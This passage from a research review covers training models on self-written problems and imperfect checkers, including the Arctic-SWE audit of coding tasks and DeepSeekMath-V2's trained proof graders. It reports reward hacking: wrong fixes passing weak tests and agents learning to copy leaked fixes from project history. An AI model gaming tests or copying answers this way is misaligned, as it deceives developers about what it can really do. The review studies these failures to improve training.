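3. A program checks that the original code passes the tests, that the broken code fails some of them, and that every changed file contributes to the failure.
4. In its second role, the model receives the broken code and the missing tests, and has to repair the code so that it passes them.
5. If a repair fails, the system can use the resulting code as a new bug.

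The repositories came with their dependencies installed, but the model received no bug reports or instructions for running the tests. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a copy trained in the same repositories on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. On the benchmarks, the model had to work from bug descriptions in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never included.

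In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller coding model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks written by a separate model. The task writer starts from a real repository and produces a problem description, a correct repair and hidden tests. The small model attempts the task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the task writer can revise the task and try again.

Often it only has to change the description. One task was to repair a function that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. Three versions of the task had the same code, correct repair and tests, but different descriptions. The model always failed when the description did not say whether the endpoints counted, and always succeeded when it named the faulty method and quoted the error message. The model passed 50% of the time when the description defined the interval precisely but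 did not say where the fault was.

Training had five rounds, each with about 300 new tasks written for the latest version of the model. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% to 49.1%, 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and 61.5%. Training on about 300 real tasks, filtered to suit the same model, gave 48.0%, compared with 49.1% after the first synthetic round. The one-point difference on 500 problems is too small to show that either kind of task is better. Synthetic tasks are useful mainly because a developer can generate more of them as the model improves.

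The final score may also be slightly inflated, because Kim and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to choose which version of the model to carry into the next round. On SWE-bench Pro, which they did not use for that choice, the final model solved 37.6% of the tasks.

### When the problems stop helping

Liu and colleagues claim that models training on their own problems "inevitably plateau or collapse" without outside material. They argue that errors build up when nothing outside the model checks the questions and answers, and that a proposer with no knowledge beyond the solver's tends to write simple, repetitive questions. Here the problems themselves get worse, unlike in model collapse, which comes from imitating model-written text.

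R-Zero's falling label accuracy supports the first reason, but "inevitably" is too strong. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies the idea to models that interpret images, using no outside data, and reports that average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off after about 200 steps on tests that resembled its training tasks, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving. At least some plateaus therefore depend on model size.

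Wei and colleagues show why an outside checker may still not be enough. In Go, a player can win only by beating the opponent, so both sides have to keep improving. But a proposer can earn its highest reward without teaching the solver anything, for example by writing a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. Requiring the test to give the same result on every run does not solve this, because the test could determine its result from a scrambled version of the solver's code, which is different for each attempt.

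A proposer can also get stuck on one kind of problem. If the solver has difficulty with long multiplication, the proposer can keep the pass rate at its target by adding digits whenever the solver improves, and never pose any other kind of problem. Each task would look well chosen judging by its pass rate, even though the solver was learning only multiplication.

These strategies are theoretical, but Wei and colleagues did see problems become trivial in practice. When they told the model only to introduce bugs, it mostly made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and also letting it undo past changes from the project's history worked best. In Absolute Zero, showing the proposer its past tasks and asking for something different served a similar purpose. Without those examples, the average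 score fell from 46.8 to 43.8.

It is less clear how much it helps to reward a proposer for the right difficulty. Wei and colleagues found that a rescaled version of Absolute Zero's formula worked about as well as rewarding any valid bug. They suspect that a pass rate measured on a few attempts is too noisy to guide the proposer. In Absolute Zero, training the proposer at all added only 1.4 points. The choice of reward mattered more in SPICE, where Absolute Zero's formula gave an average of 40.7 and a reward that peaks at a 50% pass rate gave 44.9. FrogNano avoids the question by measuring each task's pass rate and revising the task directly.

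If the proposer learns little from its reward, it is also less likely to discover strategies that stop the solver from learning. Wei and colleagues recommend limiting how far the proposer moves from its original instructions and basing its problems on large, varied collections of real material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) takes a similar approach with R-Zero's loop, showing the proposer a few human examples and mixing human problems into the solver's training.

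New problems seem to matter. A model that trained only on a stored collection of bugs from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept writing new ones. But in FrogNano's fifth round, new tasks made the same way brought smaller gains than before. Kim and colleagues switched to a stronger task writer and harder tasks, and the model improved by another 2.4 points. Bug fixes fell from 85% of tasks in the first round to 41%, with more requests for new features and faster code. The team changed several things at once, so it is unclear which helped.

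All these runs were short. FrogNano trained for 1,000 updates over five rounds, SPICE for 640 steps and the software self-play for 150, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Runs this short can't show whether self-written problems would remain useful in the longer runs a large laboratory might want.

### Can a closed loop create information?

A common objection to all of this is that a model cannot learn anything new from itself. Information theory has a precise version. Let W be the facts about the world, M the model before the loop starts, and S everything the loop then produces. If S depends on the world only through M, then

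I(W; S) ≤ I(W; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. However long the loop runs, its output cannot reveal more about the world than the original model did.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. The rules of chess fit on a page and, in the formula's sense, contain all the information about who wins under perfect play from any position, but someone who has just read them plays badly. AlphaZero became very strong by working out consequences of rules it already had. Similarly, a model may know every rule of Python and still make mistakes when it traces a twenty-line program. Running the program reveals the mistake, and training on the result can make the model more reliable.

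Absolute Zero tests this half of the argument most directly, because an interpreter contributes little except Python's rules and accurate computation. The model got better at reasoning about programs and at mathematics, although the comparison with the instruction-tuned Qwen suggests that it already had some of this ability. ReSyn provides more evidence that computation helps, since the model learned more from checking programs than from model-written answers.

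R-Zero's training loop has no outside checker and relies on a majority vote among the model's own attempts. The model improves as long as the vote is more accurate than a single attempt, so spending compute on many attempts does help. But the vote can't correct a mistake that most attempts share.

FrogNano provides some evidence against the suspicion that such training only makes existing abilities more reliable. Its lead over the base model was as large with eight attempts per task as with one. If training had only made the model more consistent, that lead should have started to shrink. But eight attempts is a small number, and in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base models overtook the trained ones only with many attempts.

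Wei and colleagues argue that a person who interacted only with a Python interpreter could master every detail of the language, but would not discover the knowledge in real software projects that does not follow from Python's rules. A payroll program, for instance, depends on tax law. Self-play on real repositories can use such knowledge because people have already written it into the code.

SPICE's experiment with and without documents is relevant to this half, but it doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because the documents also make the questions more varied. A question like the one about the alien eclipse is mainly a geometry exercise. The only fact the solver has to supply is the Sun's diameter, which it recalled correctly in the published example. A question like the earlier one about the Moon's diameter can teach a fact, because the reward depends on a number from outside the model.

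Changing the documents had a clearer effect on what the model learned. With mathematical documents alone, it averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with general documents alone.

A search engine can provide facts as well. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains one model to write questions for another, which can search for the answers. It reports results that match or exceed those of systems trained on curated questions. It also notes that earlier loops without outside data often do poorly on open-ended factual questions, partly because their training data lacks variety.

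None of the experiments tests whether a model can decide which problems are worth learning to solve. Zhao and colleagues chose the three kinds of question in Absolute Zero, and ReSyn used a list of topics that its researchers had approved. In the software experiments, people had written the repositories for their own purposes, so even the bugs a model wrote itself were in code that somebody had found useful. The experiment that simply told the model to introduce bugs came closest to leaving it the choice, and the model made one-line changes.

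## Arctic-SWE: what happens when the tests accept wrong answers

Tests for real software are much weaker checks than Lean or a Python interpreter. Each test checks one behaviour of the program, so an incorrect change can still pass all of them. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens in public training tasks for coding agents, and how much it harms the models that train on them. The data company Snowflake led and published the study.

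### A rename that renames nothing

In each of these tasks, the agent has to edit code to fix a bug or make a change described in an issue, and its reward depends on tests. The task also includes a gold patch, a reference fix usually written by the project's own developers. People who build collections of such tasks normally check that the tests fail on the original code and pass once the gold patch is applied.

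One task comes from Amaranth, a Python toolkit for designing digital circuits. Python 3.11 renamed the class EnumMeta to EnumType, and the issue is a request to rename Amaranth's own version to match. The original code fails the tests because they import EnumType, which it doesn't define. The gold patch passes them, so the task satisfies the standard check.

To probe the tests, a language model wrote a one-line fix, `EnumType = EnumMeta`. This adds a second name for the class, which is still called EnumMeta. The fix passed all 20 tests and earned full reward. A proper rename earned the same reward, so training on this task does not favor the real fix.

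A task from the image library Pillow has a worse test. It calls a function that should invert a black-and-white image, but it doesn't check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

Tests can also be too strict. In a task from a Microsoft Azure tool, the help text left out one option. A patch fixed this by adding the option to the printed text, but it got no credit because the test expected the function to return the text instead of printing it.

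### Auditing 21,099 tasks

Liu and colleagues collected 21,099 tasks from three public sets: R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Researchers built the two newer sets because good tasks were scarce. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, argue that a shortage of large collections with reliable tests holds back reinforcement learning for coding. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, call the lack of good data a fundamental bottleneck. They used a team of AI agents to build Scale-SWE automatically.

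The standard check removed 3,238 tasks. In about half of these, the gold patch did not pass the task's tests. For each of the remaining 17,861 tasks, an agent based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B read the issue, the tests and the gold patch. It then wrote plausible wrong fixes and correct fixes that differed from the gold patch, and ran the tests on them.

| Result of the audit | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
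| Tests reward a plausible wrong fix | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a correct fix | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something other than the issue | 885 | 5.0% |
| Gold patch does not fully fix the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Audit error or failed rewrite | 56 | 0.3% |
| Accepted after rewriting the issue | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| Accepted unchanged | 6,267 | 35.1% |

So only 42% of the tasks that had passed the standard check were fit for training. In the rewritten tasks, the tests required reasonable behaviour that was missing from the issue, so the agent added it to the issue.

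The 30% figure could be too low, because some sets of tests may accept wrong fixes that the search missed. It could also be too high, because a language model classified the fixes as wrong and nobody independently repeated its tests. When the same model was later used to strengthen the 5,351 sets of tests labeled weak, it reclassified 281 of them as not weak.

OpenAI audited two benchmarks in 2026 and mostly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct answers. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, those that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. For one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`,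 but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall some of the problems or their fixes from training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of the tasks according to OpenAI's agents, and in 9.4% according to human reviewers.

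These shares are far below the 30% in the training sets, but OpenAI was less likely than Liu and colleagues to find tests that accept wrong fixes. Its first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, and such tests make a problem look solved. In the second, reviewers examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. Liu and colleagues' agent tried to get a wrong fix past the tests of every task.

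They also tested their own models on both benchmarks, so their absolute scores are not very reliable. Comparisons between two versions of the same model are more reliable because both versions are tested on the same flawed problems.

### Training on better tests

Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the defects matter. Both used Qwen3.5-4B, which FrogNano also started from, and changed only the training tasks.

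The first experiment compared training on the 7,500 accepted tasks with training on 7,500 others from the same three sets, in the same proportions. Most of the others had passed the standard check but failed the audit. R2E-Gym had too few rejected tasks, so 657 accepted ones filled the gap, which probably makes the measured difference too small. According to Snowflake's announcement, the model trained on the accepted tasks led at all five checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, by 1.3 to 7.5 points. By step 250, it had also solved 35.3% of its training tasks on all eight attempts in a group, while the other model had done so for 23.8% of its own.

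The rejected tasks had many kinds of defect, so this experiment cannot show how much harm comes from accepting wrong fixes. In the second experiment, which measures this, Qwen3.8-27B added stricter checks to the tests that had accepted a wrong fix, and succeeded for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks. Every new check had to follow from the issue or from the software's established behaviour, and the gold patch still had to pass. Liu and colleagues then trained the model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

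The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps. Yet the model trained with the stronger tests appeared to be learning less. By step 250 it had mastered 29.0% of its tasks, compared with 40.9% for the other model.

So the better model had mastered more of its tasks in the first experiment and fewer in the second. A developer who watches only the training scores can't tell whether a model is learning to fix bugs or to pass weak tests.

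Snowflake's announcement calls the 12-point gap in mastery "mastery that was never real". The paper's appendix is more cautious, because the two models learned from different rewards and so may also have differed in real ability. Liu and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts the trained model used, and most of their comparisons rest on a single run of each kind.

The repairs made another 4,889 tasks usable, for a total of 12,389. A model wrote the new tests, so compute replaced work that software testers would otherwise have done. But that model was much larger than the one it helped to train, and it relied on the gold patches to check its work. A laboratory would have neither advantage if it were improving the world's strongest model on problems nobody has solved.

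### Leaked answers

An agent can also earn reward by finding an existing fix instead of writing its own. Many training tasks came with the project's full history, including the later change that fixed the bug. An agent with internet access could also find the fix online.

Models learn to use such leaks quickly. In one run of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 without countermeasures, the model looked through the later history in about 5% of attempts at step 10 and 99% by step 200. Looking there raised the average reward by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, so training kept reinforcing it.

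A model can also do this without special training. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro with the leaks open, and it used them in 19. It scored 65%, compared with 50% when they were closed. They also cite an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, in which closing the leaks lowered one leading model's score on the same benchmark from 87.1% to 73.0%. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

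A developer can fix a benchmark by closing the leak and running the test again, but has to retrain a model that has spent 200 steps learning to look up answers. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues removed the later history from every task and blocked the agent's access to the internet.

### What the recipe added, and what the data added

Better tasks accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Before changing any data, Liu and colleagues worked on the training program. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model for many passes on 160 tasks that it had solved at least once in four attempts, to see whether it could learn them all. Two public training programs, adapted to this model, reached about 70% and then lost much of their gains, although one recovered.

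In a simple account of training, a model learns unsolved tasks at rate g and forgets solved ones at rate d, so the share it has solved levels off at g/(g + d). If it learns 9% of the unsolved tasks in each round and forgets 1% of the solved ones, it will never get beyond 90%, however long it trains. This ceiling comes from the training program, and adding problems or compute does not remove it.

Part of the problem was again that a check was too lenient. Agents act by writing commands in a fixed format, and training programs often repair a malformed command and run it. If the attempt then succeeds, training reinforces the malformed command too. Liu and colleagues wrote 13 malformed turns and found that four public training programs still ran most of those that applied to them. The team then gave no reward to attempts containing malformed turns, and fixed several mismatches between the software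 that generates attempts and the software that updates the model. After these changes, about 96% of the model's attempts at the 160 tasks succeeded, and the success rate stayed at that level.

With this program, Liu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks, leaving their issues and tests unchanged. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. FrogNano, trained on newly written tasks, had reached 61.5% using 256,000 attempts. The Arctic-SWE model reached its best score after 43,520 attempts, about a sixth as many.

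The saving is probably smaller than that. The 43,520 figure counts attempts only up to the best checkpoint, while FrogNano's figure covers all five of its rounds. It also leaves out groups that the program discarded because every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Early in the run, these made up about half of all attempts. The model's scores also varied between checkpoints, and averaged 58.4% between updates 300 and 500.

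Even so, the result weakens the case for constantly writing new tasks. FrogNano's own training program had reached only 48.0–53.4% on real tasks, so synthetic tasks seemed essential for going further. Arctic-SWE matched FrogNano with a fixed set of tasks. Nobody has published a run that combines FrogNano's tasks with the Arctic-SWE program, so how much the new tasks would add is unclear.

Training on the 7,500 accepted tasks then produced a model that scored 65.0%. The results on SWE-bench Pro make this three-point improvement less convincing:

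| Benchmark | Before training | 3,606 unchanged tasks | 7,500 accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.4 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 1 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 2 | 37.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 |
| Version 2, Python tasks only | 46.6 | 64.8 | 68.1 |

Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to choose the best checkpoint and the sampling settings, and kept Pro for the final evaluation. The accepted tasks did not raise the overall score on Pro, although the score on its Python tasks rose (all the training tasks were in Python). The two runs also used different sets of tasks and a few different training settings. The controlled experiments are therefore better evidence than the rise from 62.0% to 65.0% that good tests help.

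The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 56.2% to 65.7%. Snowflake announced that the model trained on the same 7,500 tasks, but according to the paper's appendix, it trained on 12,389, including those with strengthened tests, and two other settings also changed.

After its peak, the smaller model's score fell from 64.2% at step 250 to 55.6% at step 450, measured with the same sampling settings. The training score hardly showed this decline, because the program stopped using a task once all eight attempts in a group had succeeded and counted it as solved from then on. By step 450, the program had retired 48% of the tasks. Each of these counted as 1, and the model averaged 0.258 on the rest, so the reported score was 0.614.

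Liu and colleagues retested the smaller model on tasks it had retired by step 350. It averaged about 0.95 at that step, so it had learned them, but only 0.85 at step 500. Part of the loss came from badly formatted output. The larger model retired tasks at nearly the same rate and forgot almost nothing, so Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller one lacked the capacity to keep old skills while it worked on harder tasks. A solved task becomes useful again when the model starts to forget it, so a developer with a fixed set of tasks may get more from them by occasionally returning to old ones.

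### Why hard problems need stricter checks

A small rate of false accepts can do little harm on easy tasks and a lot on hard ones. Let p be the model's true pass rate on a task, and f the chance that the tests reward a wrong attempt. Assume that they never reject a correct one. A share p of all attempts is correct and earns reward, and a share f(1 − p) is wrong and earns reward anyway. The wrong share of the rewarded attempts is therefore

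f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

| True pass rate | f = 0.1% | f = 2% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% | 28% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 80% | 95% |

Tests that wrongly accept one bad attempt in fifty are good enough for a task that the model solves half the time. But if the model solves a task only once in 200 attempts, four out of five attempts that those tests reward are wrong. To keep that share below 10%, the fraction of bad attempts that the tests accept, f, has to stay under about 0.6% for a task the model solves 5% of the time, and under about 0.06% for one it solves 0.5% of the time. A stronger model needs harder problems to keep improving, so it also needs much stricter tests.

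More attempts don't help, because they add right and wrong answers that pass the tests in the same proportion. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in 2024 about models that keep trying until an answer passes. They showed that when the tests are imperfect, no amount of compute can raise this method's accuracy above a certain limit. On two sets of short programming problems, weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed. A weak model therefore could not match the first-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one, however often it tried.

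Extra compute can make the problem worse in training. Developers use larger groups of attempts to learn from tasks with very low pass rates, where false accepts outnumber real successes. At a pass rate of 0.5%, a group of 64 attempts contains a correct one only 27% of the time. If the tests also accept 2% of wrong attempts, about 80% of groups contain at least one rewarded attempt, and most of those groups look useful only because the tests accepted a wrong attempt.

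Choosing tasks by pass rate doesn't remove the problem either. If a model cannot solve a task but the tests accept 10% of its wrong attempts, the task's measured pass rate is 10%, and a filter for suitable difficulty would keep it.

### How much error training tolerates

Whether a model can learn anything when 80% of the rewarded attempts are wrong depends on which wrong attempts the tests accept.

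Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task, and the tests accept all 5 correct attempts and 20 wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.025. If the 20 are a random sample of the wrong attempts, a wrong attempt earns 0.020 on average, slightly below the overall average, while a correct one earns 1. Training still favours correct attempts overall, although the signal is noisy. But if all 20 use the same shortcut, and that shortcut always passes, it earns as much reward as a correct solution and appears four times as often, so training reinforces it more.

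*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the theory for random errors. The effect of training depends on the share of correct attempts that earn reward minus the share of wrong attempts that do. If the difference is positive, errors mostly slow training down, and more compute makes up for it. If it is zero or negative, more compute brings no improvement or makes the model worse. With no false rejections and a false-accept rate of 2%, the difference is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The paper also finds that, for the same difference, a high rate of false accepts often does more harm than a high rate of false rejections.

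Experiments with random errors mostly give similar results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and added errors to the rewards. With error rates of up to 20%, the average result was within one percentage point of the result without added errors. At 30%, it was within about two points. They caution that the true losses could be larger and that the error rate alone does not determine what a model learns.

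Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on wrong answers gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on correct ones. That was no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in the expected format. Shao and colleagues, who had tested random rewards, had also reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked those wrong answers, found that at least 16% were correct, and removed the correct ones before running their own comparison.

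The wrong answers had come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so they were mistakes it already tended to make. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers, and its output was less varied. With more than one attempt per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Smaller shares of wrong answers did less damage. When 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower.

Human mistakes cause similar losses. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a set of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and corrected the 372 that had errors. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

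*Checking the Checkers* reconciles these results in the same way, by distinguishing random errors from wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. Weak software tests are closer to the second kind because they accept the same wrong fix every time, so a model can find it repeatedly. The size of the effect in Arctic-SWE fits this explanation, since replacing only the tests made a difference of several points.

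Correcting the rewards afterwards is difficult for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) adjusts the training signal to allow for a checker's errors. Such corrections assume the errors are random and the developer knows how common they are. Zhu and Kang tried a correction of this type and several other improved training methods on data with half the answers wrong. None did much better than ordinary GRPO, and all stayed more than 3% below training on clean data.

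The error rate can also change during training, as it did when the share of attempts searching for leaked fixes rose from 5% to 99%. *Checking the Checkers* therefore recommends measuring false accepts and false rejections on the model's own attempts at the start and end of training.

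## DeepSeekMath-V2: when the judge must itself be trained

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to grade them. It also avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit such judges. In November 2025, it reversed both choices in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which trained one language model to write proofs in ordinary language and another to grade them, without an answer key or a formal checker such as Lean.

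### What an answer key misses

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Models make less obvious versions of the same mistake. If a contest problem asks for the largest possible value of something, a model can infer the right number from a few cases without showing that nothing larger is possible. Training on final answers rewards this as much as a complete proof.

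Proof problems have no final answer to compare. The problem includes the conclusion to be proved, so an attempt can end with it even if the steps before it are wrong. DeepSeek found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs. These models also often accepted proofs with obvious flaws, so DeepSeek could not simply use one of them as the grader.

### Training the verifier

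DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, mostly from olympiads and national team selection tests. One of its existing models wrote proofs and revised them several times. Mathematical experts then graded a random sample, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The paper does not report how many proofs they graded.

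These grades trained the verifier, which reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 earns full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. To fix this, DeepSeek also had experts grade a set of the verifier's reports, then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the flaws in a report are real and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with an invented flaw could earn nothing.

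The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores stayed as accurate as before. The true improvement may be smaller, because the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier.

### A prover that grades its own work

The verifier's scores became the reward for a third model, the prover. DeepSeek noticed that when the prover wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found errors. It therefore made the prover end every proof with a self-assessment and rewarded both parts:

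reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on how close the prover's own grade comes to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's opinion of the reasons given. With full marks for the reasons, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover claims 1 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
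| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the prover earns most by predicting the verifier's score. Reporting a fatal error earns 0.24, while repairing it can earn 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix errors before finishing. However, because the reward measures agreement with the verifier, a prover that reports an error the verifier overlooked earns less than one that does not.

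### Replacing the human graders

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new graded examples to keep up. People grade hard proofs slowly. DeepSeek at first gave its experts the verifier's reports to speed them up, then automated the grading:

1. The verifier writes several independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each report that finds a flaw several times, and the majority decides whether the report is valid.
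3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no report contains a genuine flaw, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or drop out of the data.

Running a weak verifier many times makes it much more reliable, provided its mistakes are random. If it detects a certain flaw 20% of the time, the chance that every report misses the flaw is 17% with eight independent reports and less than one in a million with 64. But if the verifier doesn't detect that kind of flaw at all, more reports won't help, because it will accept the same error every time, as weak software tests do.

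The prover and the verifier are also likely to share blind spots, because in each round of training the prover started as a copy of the newly trained verifier. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs.

The automatic procedure did all the grading in the last two rounds. The paper does not give the total number of rounds, but there must have been at least three, since people graded proofs before that. DeepSeek says quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgement, but gives no figures. Compute replaced the human graders only after people had written the problems, set the grading standards and supplied the first grades.

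### The competition results

For the competition results, experts graded the model's best proofs:

| Competition | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American university students) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 points |

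The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam exam was 90. These results are strong evidence that a trained judge can support learning in a subject without automatic checks, because the people who graded these proofs were independent of the verifier.

The model also did an extensive search for these proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 assessments of each proof. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight assessments, favoring those that described flaws, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 assessments or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also received 64 assessments, a full search would produce about 8,000 proofs and half a million assessments per problem. We can't tell from the competition scores how much of the success came from training and how much from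 this search.

DeepSeek also compared single attempts by its model, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of China's national high school league, and its model did best in all five subject areas. But DeepSeek's own verifier graded these attempts, which favours a prover trained to satisfy it.

### When judging is easier than producing

A model can learn from its own grades only if it grades answers better than it produces them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures it as the rise in accuracy when a model discards the answers it grades as wrong.

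Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It then approves 32 of the right answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 answers it keeps, 64% are right, compared with 40% of the original 100. The gap is 24 percentage points, and training on those 50 answers could improve the model. If it approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and the filtered answers would be no better than the originals.

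Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and found that how much a model gained from checking its own answers varied widely between tasks. On factual questions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 41% correctly, and self-checking improved this by less than one point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9%, and filtering its answers through its own checks raised this to 26%. Smaller Qwen models gained almost nothing on the puzzles, which shows that even a task that is easy to check by rule can be too hard for a particular model to check.

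The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when models repeatedly trained on their own approved answers to school word problems, regardless of model size. Pass@k fell for large k, so the models could no longer answer some questions that they had occasionally answered correctly before.

Those were base models from 2023 and 2024. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including models trained for reasoning. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checks by a different model family. Stronger models were also more likely to approve wrong solutions when the solutions came from themselves or closely related models. Reasoning training made self-checking even less useful, perhaps because reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96%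 of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of answers from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The finding on facts also needs a qualification, since there can be a gap for facts a model has half learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could generally tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves, and the gap usually closed as they saw the fact more often. The results may differ partly because Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models to judge answers they were given, while Song and colleagues asked them to judge their own.

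There is a gap in creative writing too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models write several stories and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than single attempts, by a margin that grew with the number of stories and the size of the model.

DeepSeekMath-V2 suggests that if a model isn't already better at judging proofs than at writing them, developers can create that gap by training the judge on expert grades, and maintain it by spending more compute on judging as the prover improves. The method needed experts at the start, and much of the research since 2025 aims to replace them with something cheaper.

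### Rubrics

A rubric divides a vague question of quality into specific ones. For a medical answer, the criteria might include naming the likely diagnosis, warning about a drug interaction and avoiding jargon. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, working from reference answers. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the attempts. In one version, it decided whether an attempt met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

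reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that missed only the important one would score 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65. In the version that usually worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall score.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards on 1,000 cases from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which doctors had written grading criteria:

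| What the judge used to reward the model | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

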